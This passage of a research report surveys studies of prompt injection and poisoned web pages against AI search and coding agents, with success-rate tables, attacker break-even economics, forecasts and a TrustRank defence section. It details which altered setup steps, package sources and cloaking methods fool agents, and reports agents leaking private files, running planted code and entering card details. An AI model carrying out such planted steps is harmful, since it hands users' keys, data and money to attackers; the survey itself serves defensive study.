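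For each agent and topic, the researchers identified the user-written page that came up most often, frequently a Reddit thread. They then put a program between the agent and the search API so that they could alter results without changing the live web. Whenever that page came up, the program added to its excerpt about 13 words recommending a made-up product or business. Otherwise, the agent saw ordinary results.

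| Agent | Runs that returned the changed page | Of those, reports naming the fake | All reports naming the fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Across all runs, 22–37% of reports cited the planted text. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of all reports, but that range excludes runs where the changed page never came up.

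A real attacker would probably do worse on retrieval, because the researchers chose each page after seeing what the same questions returned. The planted words also made up about a third of the excerpt the agent read, but this second advantage seems to matter less. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, and 30–53% of the reports still named the fake when a changed page came up.

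The results varied widely by topic. Of the 11 topics, cancelling Comcast is the closest to a how-to search, and its reports named the fake in 41–62% of runs that returned the changed page. The rate was 45–100% for a made-up roadside-assistance service but only 0–30% for a made-up cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. The attack never began for weight-loss supplements because hardly any user-written page came up for more than one question.

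Rates were lower when the questions varied more. The researchers adapted 460 questions about supplements from Reddit posts and tried to get Co-STORM to recommend a compound that doesn't exist. The planted text came up in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of all reports named the compound.

The researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial products without planting false text on the live web, but they counted the sources those products cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those cited by OpenAI's Deep Research. An attacker who edits Reddit threads therefore seems to have far more opportunities with the Google product, although citations don't show everything an agent read.

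### How much forced insertion inflates the result

Most experiments skip retrieval and put the poisoned page in the agent's search results. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* started this way, then made the agents find the page themselves, which gives some idea of how much skipping retrieval affects the results.

The researchers took 641 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. For each one, they picked a wrong answer and had a model write a document supporting it. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer exactly matched that wrong answer. The agents ran on two of OpenAI's open-weight models from 2025, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

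When the researchers inserted the document into the results, about 80% of attacks succeeded. When they instead mixed the planted documents into a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones and let the agents search it, the larger model gave the wrong answer 22.9% of the time. The rate was 18.5% when the planted documents supported separate facts in the question instead of answering it directly.

If agents that saw the page were equally likely to believe it in both tests, a success rate of 22.9% means that they retrieved it in about 29% of runs. Forced insertion overstated the attack's success by a factor of about 3.5. The factor would probably be much larger on the open web, because the collection used a simple keyword search that ignores a site's reputation, and the researchers had written each document to fit a question they already knew.

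The 80% figure may also overstate how readily agents accept a page's claims when good alternatives exist. The questions were hard: gpt-oss-120b answered only 21.9% of them correctly with a clean collection, so it usually had no right answer to compare with the planted one. An agent looking up a rare error message may also lack a right answer for comparison. After reading the planted document, the agents searched less and reported more confidence, even though they often found nothing to support the document's answer.

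### One bad page among five good ones

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, gave agents real web pages alongside a bad one. Each search returned five real pages, and the researchers added one bad page, written by a model, to the first search's results. They wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: hidden advertising, bias, harmful advice, prompt injection and misinformation. They tested 17 models between September and November 2025 and ran each case three times. Another model judged whether the final answer contained the intended harm, and human reviewers agreed with it more than 95% of the time.

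The attack's success rate depended on the model and on how the agent searched. GPT-4.1-mini went wrong in 90.5% of runs when given the results of one fixed search, in 77.8% when it could choose its own searches, and in 57.4% inside a deep-research agent. Agents that search again can find pages that contradict the bad one. By late 2025, the best models usually resisted a single bad page surrounded by good ones. When they could choose their own searches, GPT-5 went wrong in 5.0% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 4.6%.

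The researchers kept a case only if it had already fooled an agent running on a small model, Qwen3-8B, so these rates are higher than they would be for a random set of cases. But the rates may also understate the risk from a criminal, who would tell the model writing the bad pages to make them persuasive, which the researchers didn't do.

Dong and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without web search, this time without inserting a bad page. Searching changed its answer in 46 cases. With a bad page inserted, the same model had gone wrong in 85.5% of runs. The two tests measure different things, but much of the gap must come from the earlier test guaranteeing that the agent saw a bad page.

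The agents in these three studies only wrote answers, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would carry out a harmful step. A wrong answer can still cost a person money if they act on it. Dong and colleagues mention a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page it found by searching. The code exposed the developer's private key, and the developer lost about $2,500.

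### Pages that only agents see

An attacker can also use cloaking against agents. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) demonstrates this with an internal test site at the software company JFrog. The site served ordinary documentation to people, but when the server detected an AI agent, it served a different page with a request to authenticate using a secret key stored on the user's computer before reading the documentation. This is an altered step, since many real services also request a key.

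The coding tool Cursor handed over the key with all three models that Zychlinski tried: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zychlinski doesn't report how many times each model ran. The setup also removed several obstacles: the mock site didn't have to rank in any search, the agent had no other documentation to compare it with, and an address inside the company may have looked safer than an outside one. The test shows that the method can work but doesn't give a useful estimate of how often it does.

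Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested whether real websites show AI agents different content from what they show people. They checked the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2026 and got usable results for 4,705 sites. They fetched each page as an ordinary Chrome browser and again under the names of various AI agents, changing nothing else about the request. Headlines and adverts rotate between visits, so the researchers loaded each page in Chrome three times and counted only differences larger than the normal variation. The method found 97% of the differences they planted in a test set.

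A visitor calling itself ChatGPT's page-fetching tool got an altered page on about 5% of the sites. Most of these alterations weren't aimed at AI, since a made-up research bot also got altered pages on 2.9% of sites. Only four sites gave agents text that was addressed to AI systems and that browsers didn't receive. Two served documentation written for coding agents, and one served an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a large news publisher, served a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which readers of the normal page couldn't see. None of the four was trying to steal anything.

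This partly fills a gap in the earlier web surveys, which visited each page as only one kind of client. Chen and colleagues found 77 sites whose text for agents contained typical injection phrases, and 76 of them served the same text to browsers. An ordinary crawl would have found the phrases on all but one of these sites.

However, popular sites are the least likely place to find criminals. The researchers also sampled about 2,000 less popular sites, but a sample that small could easily miss a few thousand poisoned pages spread across the web. Like AIR's test, theirs could also miss cloakers who check visitors' network addresses.

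Refusals were far more common than alterations. The imitation ChatGPT visitor couldn't open pages on 21% of the popular sites. Many sites seem to be rejecting impostors, since Anthropic's real fetch tool could open 77% of the pages that were blocked for an imitation of it. Refusals could still help an attacker, because an agent that can't open a trustworthy page may move on to the next result, and an attacker who runs a poisoned page wants to let the agent in. Developer documentation sites refused agents least often of any category, which limits the problem for installation guides.

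### Sending away a private file

Success rates from experiments in which agents can act aren't directly comparable, because the experiments count success at different stages of an attack. In some tasks from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), an attack counts as successful once the agent runs a setup script without reviewing its code. ReadSecBench, the benchmark in *You Told Me to Do It*, is stricter and requires private data to reach an outside server.

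ReadSecBench contains 500 real README files from GitHub. The researchers added instructions to send a private file elsewhere, worded as ordinary setup steps such as backing up or synchronising files. In the main tests, Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, had access to a terminal, the user's files and the internet. Each test used 200 of the READMEs and was repeated three times with different selections. Under the conditions most favourable to the attacker, the agent sent the file in 85% of runs.

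Direct commands worked better than suggestions, which the agent tended to skip as optional. In a smaller test with seven trials per condition, the agent uploaded the file six times when the instruction was in the README itself, seven times when it was one or two links away, and three times when it was four or five links away. At every distance, it emailed the file less often, only once or twice in seven trials. Seven trials are too few to distinguish six uploads from seven. The researchers think the model had learned to treat email as risky without applying the same caution to file transfers.

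A harness can stop an attack after the model has complied. The coding agent OpenDevin found the private file and issued the correct command to send it, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. In 46–79% of simulated runs, four other models called a function that would have leaked data. No data could leave the simulation, so these figures aren't comparable to the 85%.

The study also had 15 people review three READMEs each, and none identified a planted instruction as suspicious. However, they had been asked to improve the text's clarity and had no plans to run it, so the result is weak evidence of how carefully developers read a command before running it on their own computers.

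Sonnet 3.7 came out in early 2025, so the 85% figure is old. It's also unclear how well it would apply to a poisoned web page, because the agent was working inside a project the user had chosen, which probably made the README look more trustworthy than a search result from a stranger.

### Misspelled names and untrusted sources

Bagmar and Saraf tested newer models on changes that look much more like normal setup. They used nine combinations of harness and model: three Claude models in Claude Code, two in GitHub's Copilot CLI, three OpenAI models in Codex, and Cursor with its automatic choice of model. Each agent was asked to set up a project, with no mention of security, and the project's files contained one of 12 kinds of attack. Each combination faced most attacks ten times, but for some attacks it faced ten different packages three times each.

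An agent counted as catching the attack only if it avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything. A later warning didn't count, because many packages can run code during installation. This table shows totals across all nine combinations for seven of the tests.

| What the researchers changed | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling in a package name | 268 of 270 |
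| A plausible variant of a real name, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 |
| An added package source on an outside server | 30 of 90 |
| A package source hidden in a list of requirements | 25 of 90 |
| An added package source on the user's own machine | 17 of 90 |
| A version with a known security hole | 0 of 270 |
| An error message that recommends installing a package | 90 of 90 |

A package source is the server the installer downloads packages from. The agents were good at spotting wrong package names but bad at spotting wrong sources, probably because a model can check a name from memory. It has seen the names of popular packages many times, and security advisories often discuss misspelled ones. The model has much less information for judging an unfamiliar source. Companies often run their own package servers, and Bagmar and Saraf found the setting that adds one in more than 5,500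 README files on GitHub. They proposed this explanation but didn't test it.

An agent usually has to look at something outside the instructions to reject an unfamiliar source. In the runs where Claude Opus 4.8 refused the source on the user's own machine, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that searched for passwords and keys. In a failed run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never opened the package and reported that the setup was complete.

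The failures involving a server on the user's own machine are less serious than they look, because an outside attacker doesn't normally control that server and developers often run one for legitimate reasons. Bagmar and Saraf left this scenario out of a later test because an agent could reasonably accept it. The outside server is a better test. Three combinations refused it in all ten runs, and the other six installed from it every time.

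Models seem to miss security holes in old versions more because they don't check than because they don't know about them. They could describe the holes when asked directly, but a request to set up a project didn't prompt them to check. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 named the hole in 28 of 30 runs, each time after it had installed the package. An attacker would also find old versions harder to profit from, since somebody still has to exploit the hole.

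The error-message test is encouraging for agents that look up fixes. The agents noticed that neither the README nor the project's list of requirements mentioned the recommended package, and they refused to install it. But the test covered only one scenario. An agent that searched for the error and found a guide recommending the same package might be less suspicious, because it would have sought the advice itself.

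The weakness extends beyond Python, the language used in the main tests. Bagmar and Saraf repeated the source attack with three models on the package systems for JavaScript and Rust. Across nine pairings of a model with an untrusted source, the only refusal before installation came from Opus 4.8, when the source was an outside server for JavaScript packages.

### The same model in a different harness

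In the harness comparison mentioned earlier, Bagmar and Saraf gave Opus 4.8 the package source on the user's own machine. It caught the attack every time in Claude Code but less than a third of the time in Copilot CLI. With an outside server instead, Sonnet 4.6 missed the attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code and caught it in all 10 in Copilot CLI.

They attribute the first result to a pause that Claude Code makes before running a command, which gives the model a chance to act on its doubts. They attribute the second to security guidance in Copilot CLI's built-in prompt, which makes the model wary of unfamiliar domains. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm them because changing the harness changes the prompt, the tools and the permission rules all at once. The experiment shows that the harness matters, but not which part is responsible.

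The harness can also affect results by changing how a model carries out a routine task. Sonnet caught 37 of 60 plausible but wrong package names in Claude Code and 55 of 60 in Copilot CLI. In Claude Code it tended to run the README's installation command as written, while in Copilot CLI it first rewrote the project's list of packages and apparently corrected the names in the process.

Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, found similar gaps with Skills, the add-ons that some FakeGit repositories imitated. They hid harmful code in the examples and configuration templates of a Skill's documentation, where an agent might copy it during ordinary work. They used a model to expand a set of 81 handwritten Skills to 1,070, then loaded each one into eight combinations of harness and model, so this is another test with forced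 exposure. The table shows the three models they ran in two harnesses. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, relies on the model to refuse harmful requests, while Claude Code adds its own checks.

| Model | Harness | Wrote harmful code without running it | Ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 11.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenHands | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | Claude Code | 14.4% | 2.4% |
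| GLM-4.7 | OpenHands | 6.4% | 27.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Claude Code | 7.2% | 13.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | OpenHands | 1.5% | 25.5% |

Technical errors ended 64.5% of the MiniMax runs in OpenHands, and the researchers counted those runs as failed attacks. In the remaining runs, the model executed the harmful code 72% of the time. Codex with GPT-5.4 also had technical errors, and excluding them raises its rate from 3.8% to 9.8%.

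Sonnet ran 115 harmful Skills in OpenHands but only 25 in Claude Code, which suggests that the harness matters even for a well-trained model like Sonnet. Qu and colleagues conclude that it hardly matters for such a model, because only five of the Skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But most of the additional Skills that ran in OpenHands must have been ones for which Sonnet wrote the harmful code in Claude Code and never ran it, and whether the code runs makes a large difference to the user.

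### Do altered steps work where override instructions fail?

Bagmar and Saraf, summarising the Skills study, compare two success rates that measure different things. They write that explicit instructions succeed 0% of the time against strong defences, while the same attack hidden in documentation succeeds 11.6–33.5% of the time. The 0% comes from one combination, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and counts only harmful actions that the agent carried out. The higher range covers all eight combinations and includes code that the agent wrote but never ran.

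On the same combination, the agent carried out explicit instructions in none of 1,070 cases and hidden code in 25, or 2.3%. That difference is too large to be chance, but much smaller than the quoted difference. The explicit instructions were also crude commands to do something extra after finishing the task. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that better-written instructions might narrow the gap.

Results varied widely between attacks around the average of 2.3%. Many of the Skills were designed to do things that are hard to disguise, such as giving a stranger remote control of the computer. Sonnet ran none of the 82 that were mainly meant to send data over the network, but it ran 6.3% of those that tampered with configuration files. Only one Skill, a nine-line script that added a package source, worked on all three models in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf found the same weakness.

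Dong and colleagues' results point the same way, though less directly. They tested prompt injection and misinformation with the same models and the same kind of search results. Like an altered step, a false claim fits what the user asked for. When agents could choose their own searches, 15 of the 17 models fell for misinformation more often than for injection. GPT-5 fell for 8.3% of the misinformation and none of the injections, while OpenAI's o4-mini fell for 66% of the misinformation and 16% of the injections. The clearest exception was a version of Qwen3, which fell for 29% of the misinformation and 63% of the injections. The two sets used different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

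Override instructions are easier to recognise because they don't belong in the material. *INFUSE* describes a run in which Sonnet 4.6 was writing documentation and found a planted request in a sample data file to open the computer to remote access. The model identified the request as an injection and kept working. Such open refusals were rare, so an agent that ignores an override may never tell its user that the page was malicious. The low obedience rates in the earlier web survey were also for override instructions.

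Altered steps can fail just as badly when the model knows that a detail is wrong. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the agents caught nearly all of the altered steps that used misspelled package names. A harmful step has to fit the task and also be something the model can't easily check from memory, and an unfamiliar package source meets both conditions.

The size of the advantage is still unknown, and none of these experiments does everything needed to measure it. Researchers would have to put the same harmful action into a guide in both forms, let current agents find the guide by searching, and count how often the agents carry out the action in each version.

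## Forecast: how attackers will plant instructions

None of the attacks described so far includes all three steps: a criminal's page ranks for an agent's search, the agent follows its instructions, and the criminal profits. Any forecast must therefore extrapolate from campaigns against people and tests on agents. The forecasts and probabilities below are this report's own inferences unless attributed to someone else.

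### What carries over from attacks on people

Web pages are still cheap to make, and language models have probably made them cheaper. In Guardio's *Scamlexity* tests from August 2025, researchers gave a website-building tool one prompt and got a fake Walmart shop with realistic product listings and a working checkout.

Attackers can also still buy help. Unit 42 describes malicious SEO as a multi-million-dollar economy with its own cloaking tools, content farms and underground sellers. More recently, firms have begun selling places in chatbots' answers. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) explains how Chinese firms do this. They choose which chatbots to influence, list keywords and long-tail terms, publish articles, and ask the chatbots the same questions before and after publication. In March 2026 an exposé revealed that these methods had put a non-existent smart wristband on chatbots'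 recommendation lists. The trade survived, and the publicity made more people aware of it. These firms sell marketing, but an attacker could hire one or copy its methods.

Trusted hosts remain useful to attackers. In October 2026 a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft found 31 ordinary businesses hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons so that a visitor's chatbot would remember the business as a trusted source. Many of their sites had comment threads or forums, and Microsoft warned that a chatbot might also trust whatever strangers had posted there.

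Attackers could in principle use cloaking against agents. Zychlinski's test site could recognise agents and serve them a different page, but Chen and colleagues found hardly any popular websites that did anything similar.

### Where the comparison may fail

Agents often read several results before acting, whereas a person may copy a command from the first page that looks right. Reading more pages helps when good ones exist, but new or obscure topics have few. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about several topics on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited an invented concept within a week, but most of the posts on other topics had no effect. An attacker would presumably find it equally hard to displace the established guides to a popular program.

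Fewer people see a page that mainly agents read, so fewer can report it. But a harness can log every page an agent reads and every command it runs, which gives investigators better evidence than a victim's memory.

Many agents also run on the same model. Guardio argues that scammers no longer need to trick millions of people and "only need to break one AI model". They can buy access to that model and rehearse until the scam works, whereas they could only test older scams by attacking people and seeing how many paid. But the same scam can produce different results with the same agent. When Guardio's researchers repeatedly told Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity, to buy a watch from the fake Walmart, it sometimes refused, sometimes asked the user to finish the purchase, and sometimes entered the user's card details.

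Software flaws can be shared even more widely. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes the Plugin4Shell flaw, which affected coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google. All four failed to check that a plugin's code matched the version somebody had reviewed.

The same concentration helps defenders, because a provider can fix a weakness for all its users at once. But Google could also demote a poisoned page for everyone, and attackers still held a large share of drug search results for years. Google has done better on narrower problems. In *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams*, it reports cutting fake airline customer service scams in its search results by more than 80%.

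Prompt injection is a broader problem than fake airline numbers. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection isn't something you "solve" and move on from. By June 2026 Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate AI answers, but *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why such a policy is difficult to enforce at the source. Providers can probably block a known page or phrase quickly, but changing a model's tendency to follow plausible setup steps should take them much longer.

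### The compliance rate at which attacks pay

The earlier break-even condition, n × s × v > a + r, can be rearranged to give the lowest compliance rate at which an attack pays:

s = (a + r) / (n × v)

n is the number of agent runs that read the harmful page, and s is the share of those runs that complete the harmful step despite the harness. The values in this table are illustrative.

| | Low return | Middle | High return |
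|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs that read the page (n) | 300 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Value of a success (v) | $0.18 | $10 | $100 |
| Cost of the campaign (a + r) | $5,000 | $500 | $50 |
| Break-even compliance rate (s) | Impossible | 2% | 0.002% |

The reader numbers roughly match three visit counts from the case reports: Trend Micro's count for the last wave of shared chats, its count for the whole operation, and AdGuard's count for two pages. Those visitors were people, mostly arriving through ads, so agents might be much rarer. The lowest value is the highest price for an installation in 2011, and the other two are invented. The costs are for 1,000, 100 and 10 pages at $5 each, roughly what an article and a domain used to cost.

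The attacker earns at most $54 in the low case, even if every agent complies, while a single success in the high case earns twice the cost of the attack. This range is too wide to show whether attacks on agents are profitable today, but changing one value at a time in the middle case shows which values matter.

| Change to the middle case | Break-even compliance rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The attacker can only sell the installation, for $0.18 | Impossible |
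| Each success is worth $100 | 0.2% |
| A fix stops the attack after a tenth of the visits | 20% |
| The page already exists to fool people | Almost zero |

The middle threshold of 2% is close to the 2.3% of harmful Skills that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code, and far below the two-thirds of runs in which Bagmar and Saraf's agents installed software from an unfamiliar outside server. Those tests counted harmful actions, and an attacker wouldn't profit from all of them. Still, if an attacker chooses the altered step well, getting agents to follow it doesn't look like the main obstacle.

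Reaching 2,500 agents may be harder. Suppose 100 equally successful campaigns were behind the malicious content that AIR found in 1.4% of coding searches. Each would appear in about one search in 7,100, so one campaign would need almost 18 million searches to appear 2,500 times.

The last row of the table matters most for the forecasts. A criminal who already runs a fake installation guide to target people pays nothing extra when an agent finds it in ordinary search results. The attack on people already covers the cost of the guide, so any agent that follows the instructions is extra gain.

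### The case for expecting few attacks

A sceptic can point out that most of the planted text in the web surveys was crude. Models are also improving, and the best ones resisted most of the bad pages in Dong and colleagues' tests. Above all, criminals already make money by tricking people, so they have little reason to develop new methods.

Confirmed losses are also rare, but some recent cases are close to the kind this report covers. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a break-in at a software company, where an attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. The attacker then installed an infostealer, stole GitHub login tokens and spread a self-copying program through about 100 of the company's code repositories to steal source code. The assistant helped cause a serious loss, but the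 attacker had already hijacked the session, so the case provides little evidence about attacks through web search.

The security company Forever Security found a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents read this type of file for standing instructions, and David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that this one contained an instruction to install a known malicious package. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't work out how the file had got there.

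The closest case to a poisoned how-to page was a demonstration using llms.txt files, which many websites publish to help AI agents use their documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found such files on 120 domains pointing to names nobody had registered. The researchers registered one of these, a package name, and within an hour a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted their server, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). This shows that an agent in real use can act on bad documentation, but the demonstration didn't measure how many other agents read the same files and did nothing.

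The sceptical case is strongest against forecasts that attackers will build elaborate pages only for agents, and much weaker against the possibility that agents will follow instructions on pages criminals have already built for people.

### What specialists predict

Security companies disagreed about whether attackers would target AI systems at all in 2026. BetaNews' *AI as a target, web-based attacks and deepfakes* includes one forecast that tricking people will remain the most reliable and profitable way to break in, while Mike Walters of the software company Action1 expects AI systems to become targets. The case reports from 2026 mostly support the first forecast, although both could be true.

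Forecasters also disagreed about method. Palo Alto Networks' *6 Predictions for the AI Economy* calls the poisoning of training data a new frontier for 2026. xorlab's *The rise of agentic AI* predicts prompt injections "everywhere" and data poisoning on a smaller scale. Xorlab was probably closer about which would be more common, but "everywhere" was an exaggeration, given how few injections Khodayari and colleagues found. James Wickett, head of DryRun Security, made a more specific prediction in Knowles (2025), *AI-driven cyber threats & defences to reshape security by 2026*: attackers would move from traditional prompt injection to abusing what agents have permission to do. Altering a step in a how-to page is one way to abuse those permissions.

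The evidence for Google's forecast is mixed. Virtualization Review's *Google Cloud predicts AI driven cyber threat surge in 2026* (2025) quotes it as expecting "a significant rise in targeted attacks on enterprise AI systems". Google's scan the following April found mostly pranks. But Mandiant, which belongs to Google, responded in March to numerous incidents linked to a group whose methods included using prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants and security scanners. Attacks on companies may well have risen without leaving many visible traces on public web pages.

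In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Simon Willison made the bolder prediction that coding-agent security would suffer a "Challenger disaster" within a year. Mandiant's case is serious, but nothing described here is on that scale.

Search specialists disagree about whether defenders will win. Similarweb's *Black Hat GEO* says that search engines and chatbots consistently win the race to detect manipulation, and Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* argues that hidden prompts no longer work on models. In its test, ChatGPT and Perplexity both ignored a hidden command on a page, but the command began with the best-known injection phrase, so the test was easy. Search Engine Journal takes the opposite view and cites a July 2026 study in which hidden text in academic papers steered ChatGPT's and Gemini's reviews more than 98% of the time. Its *AI poisoning black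 hat SEO is back* adds that gaming Google had often stopped being worth the effort, but AI answers have reopened the opportunity. These writers are mostly discussing marketing, where success means a favourable mention, whereas an attacker also has to get the agent to act.

### Seven forecasts to the end of 2027

These forecasts run to 31 December 2027. Comparisons between types of attack are based on the number of publicly reported campaigns from 2027. A campaign qualifies if an agent followed its malicious instructions outside a test, or if the attackers clearly built it for agents. Comparisons use campaigns instead of pages so that one prolific group can't decide the result. A comparison with fewer than five qualifying campaigns can't be scored.

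| Subject | Forecast | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused lures | A report documents an agent that, outside a test, found a page built to fool people through search and carried out its harmful step | 80% | No such report |
| Queries | More campaigns target searches about installing tools or add-ons than searches for error messages | 75% | Campaigns aimed at error messages are at least as common |
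| Hosting | Most campaigns put their instructions on sites that publish strangers' work, such as code repositories, forums and shared chats | 60% | At least half use other sites, such as lookalike, hacked or expired domains |
| Payload | Where an agent did something harmful, altered steps outnumber override instructions by at least two to one | 80% | A lower ratio |
| Cloaking | A report documents a criminal how-to page that shows a harmful step to agents and a clean page to people | 60% | No such report |
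| Goals | Campaigns to steal passwords, keys or login sessions outnumber those that get agents to pay by at least three to one | 85% | A lower ratio |
| Paid placement | If a major search API for agents adds sponsored results by the end of 2027, a report of a malicious one follows within 12 months | 70% | Twelve months of sponsored results without such a report |

**Reused lures.** Guardio gave Comet an email linking to a real phishing page that imitated Wells Fargo. Comet treated the page as genuine and helped the user fill in the login form. Criminals had built the page for people, and Guardio found that such scams needed almost no adaptation to work on an agent. The main reason to doubt that such cases will be reported is that investigators may never check whether an agent ran the command. Many current campaigns also rely on ads, which agents may never see.

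**Queries.** The fake guides to Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Homebrew all targeted people who wanted to install something. New tools should be especially attractive targets because they have few established guides and little about them appears in models' training data. Error messages may be an even better target, because few pages compete for those searches and a language model can write thousands of pages cheaply. *Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security team in which Claude Code ran a hidden attack while trying to fix an error, even though the project contained no malicious code. Attacks through rare errors would also be less likely to be reported publicly, since hardly anyone else would see the page.

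**Hosting.** FakeGit and the operation that Trend Micro followed put their instructions on trusted sites of this kind. Search specialists have long called this "parasite SEO", which Ahrefs' *Black hat LLMO* defines as using the traffic of high-authority websites to boost your own visibility. The probability is only 60% because the fake Gemini CLI and Claude Code sites did well on lookalike domains, which are cheap and which no platform's moderators can delete. Expired domains and unclaimed names will probably be less common than trusted sites or lookalike domains. The llms.txt demonstration shows that they can work, but an attacker has to find one that agents already visit, and its owner can stop the attack by correcting a link.

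**Payload.** Altering the steps on a how-to page suits attackers who want to install malware, because the request fits the agent's task. Hidden text in résumés already tends to avoid explicit commands. Search Engine Journal describes a study of 196,682 résumés in which about 1% contained hidden injections, and more than 90% of those had only blocks of keywords, with no instruction. This is weak support, since some applicants may have been trying to fool older keyword-matching software. The best argument against expecting attackers to favor altered steps is that an override, which tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, takes almost no effort to copy onto thousands of pages on any subject, so it could be worthwhile even if it rarely worked. Web surveys that search for telltale phrases will probably continue to report mostly overrides, whichever method attackers favor.

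**Cloaking.** Attackers have sold software for hiding pages from search engines for at least a decade, and adapting it to show different text to agents shouldn't be difficult. Cloaking may also become harder to spot if many legitimate sites serve agents their own pages, because a difference between the two versions will no longer look suspicious. Green (2026), in *Why We Should Fear The Shadow Web We're Building For AI*, warns that people building a separate web for AI are forgetting lessons from SEO. But a convincing altered step doesn't need cloaking, and a page that shows it to everyone can earn money from people too. A lack of reports would be weak evidence that attackers aren't cloaking unless somebody had scanned many how-to pages from the network addresses that real agents use.

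**Goals.** Nearly all the fake guides in the case reports installed infostealers, and the attacker in Mandiant's case stole login tokens. Developers' computers may also hold keys to paid AI services, which criminals resell. Victims' bills have reached $100,000 a day in some cases, according to a Google threat report summarised in newswit's *ภัยไซเบอร์ยุค AI ระลอกใหม่ เร่งองค์กรไทยยกระดับระบบป้องกันภัยคุกคาม* (2026), though the reseller presumably earns much less. Getting agents to pay the attacker directly could become as common as data theft if many users let agents spend money without asking, because the attacker wouldn't need to find a buyer. The attacker behind the fake library that Zscaler found has already tried this.

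**Paid placement.** Criminals bought Google ads for several of the fake installation guides, and they would probably try the same with any service that showed ads to agents. The service could make this harder by verifying advertisers or refusing ads for software downloads. Cost is another obstacle. At an invented price of $2 a click, an attacker who earns $10 from each success needs more than 20% of the agents that click to comply to make a profit, while one who earns $100 needs more than 2%. Malicious ads would therefore make most sense for searches that suggest a valuable victim, such as a developer setting up access to a company's cloud account.

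## Source ranking and provenance as defences

A guide with an altered step can look just like an honest one, so defenders may learn more from who published it than from its text. A search service or harness can estimate a publisher's reputation from links, age and past complaints, and favour reputable pages. It can also check provenance, which is evidence of who published a page or package and whether anyone has changed it since. Reputation helps in judging popular software but is much less useful for new projects, and attackers can exploit it by posting on trusted sites. Provenance is harder to fake, but it exists mainly for software packages, not for the guides that recommend them.

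### How trust spreads through links

PageRank, the formula behind Google's original ranking, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed a way to counter networks of spam pages that link to one another. It starts from a small set of seed pages that a person has checked. Trust then spreads from these pages along links, on the assumption that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

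Each page divides its trust equally among the pages it links to, and each link passes on only part of it. The trust score t of a page p is:

t(p) = α × Σ t(q) / ω(q) + (1 − α) × d(p)

The sum covers every page q that links to p, and ω(q) is the number of pages that q links to. The starting share d(p) is 1/k for each of k seeds and zero for all other pages. The factor α, which Gyöngyi and colleagues set to 0.85, controls how much trust passes through each link. PageRank uses the same formula but gives every page an equal starting share.

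The paper introduces its notation with a web of four pages. This table uses the same links, with invented labels and page 2 as the only seed.

| Page | Links to | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A new project's own guide | 2 | 0 |
| 2. Official documentation (seed) | 3 | 0.235 |
| 3. A popular tutorial | 2 and 4 | 0.200 |
| 4. A poisoned guide | None | 0.085 |

Page 3 gets 0.85 × 0.235 = 0.200 from the official documentation. Page 3 splits its trust between two links, so the poisoned guide gets 0.85 × 0.200 / 2 = 0.085. The documentation also gets 0.085 from page 3, plus 0.15 for being the seed, which adds up to its score of 0.235. A computer finds these values by applying the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

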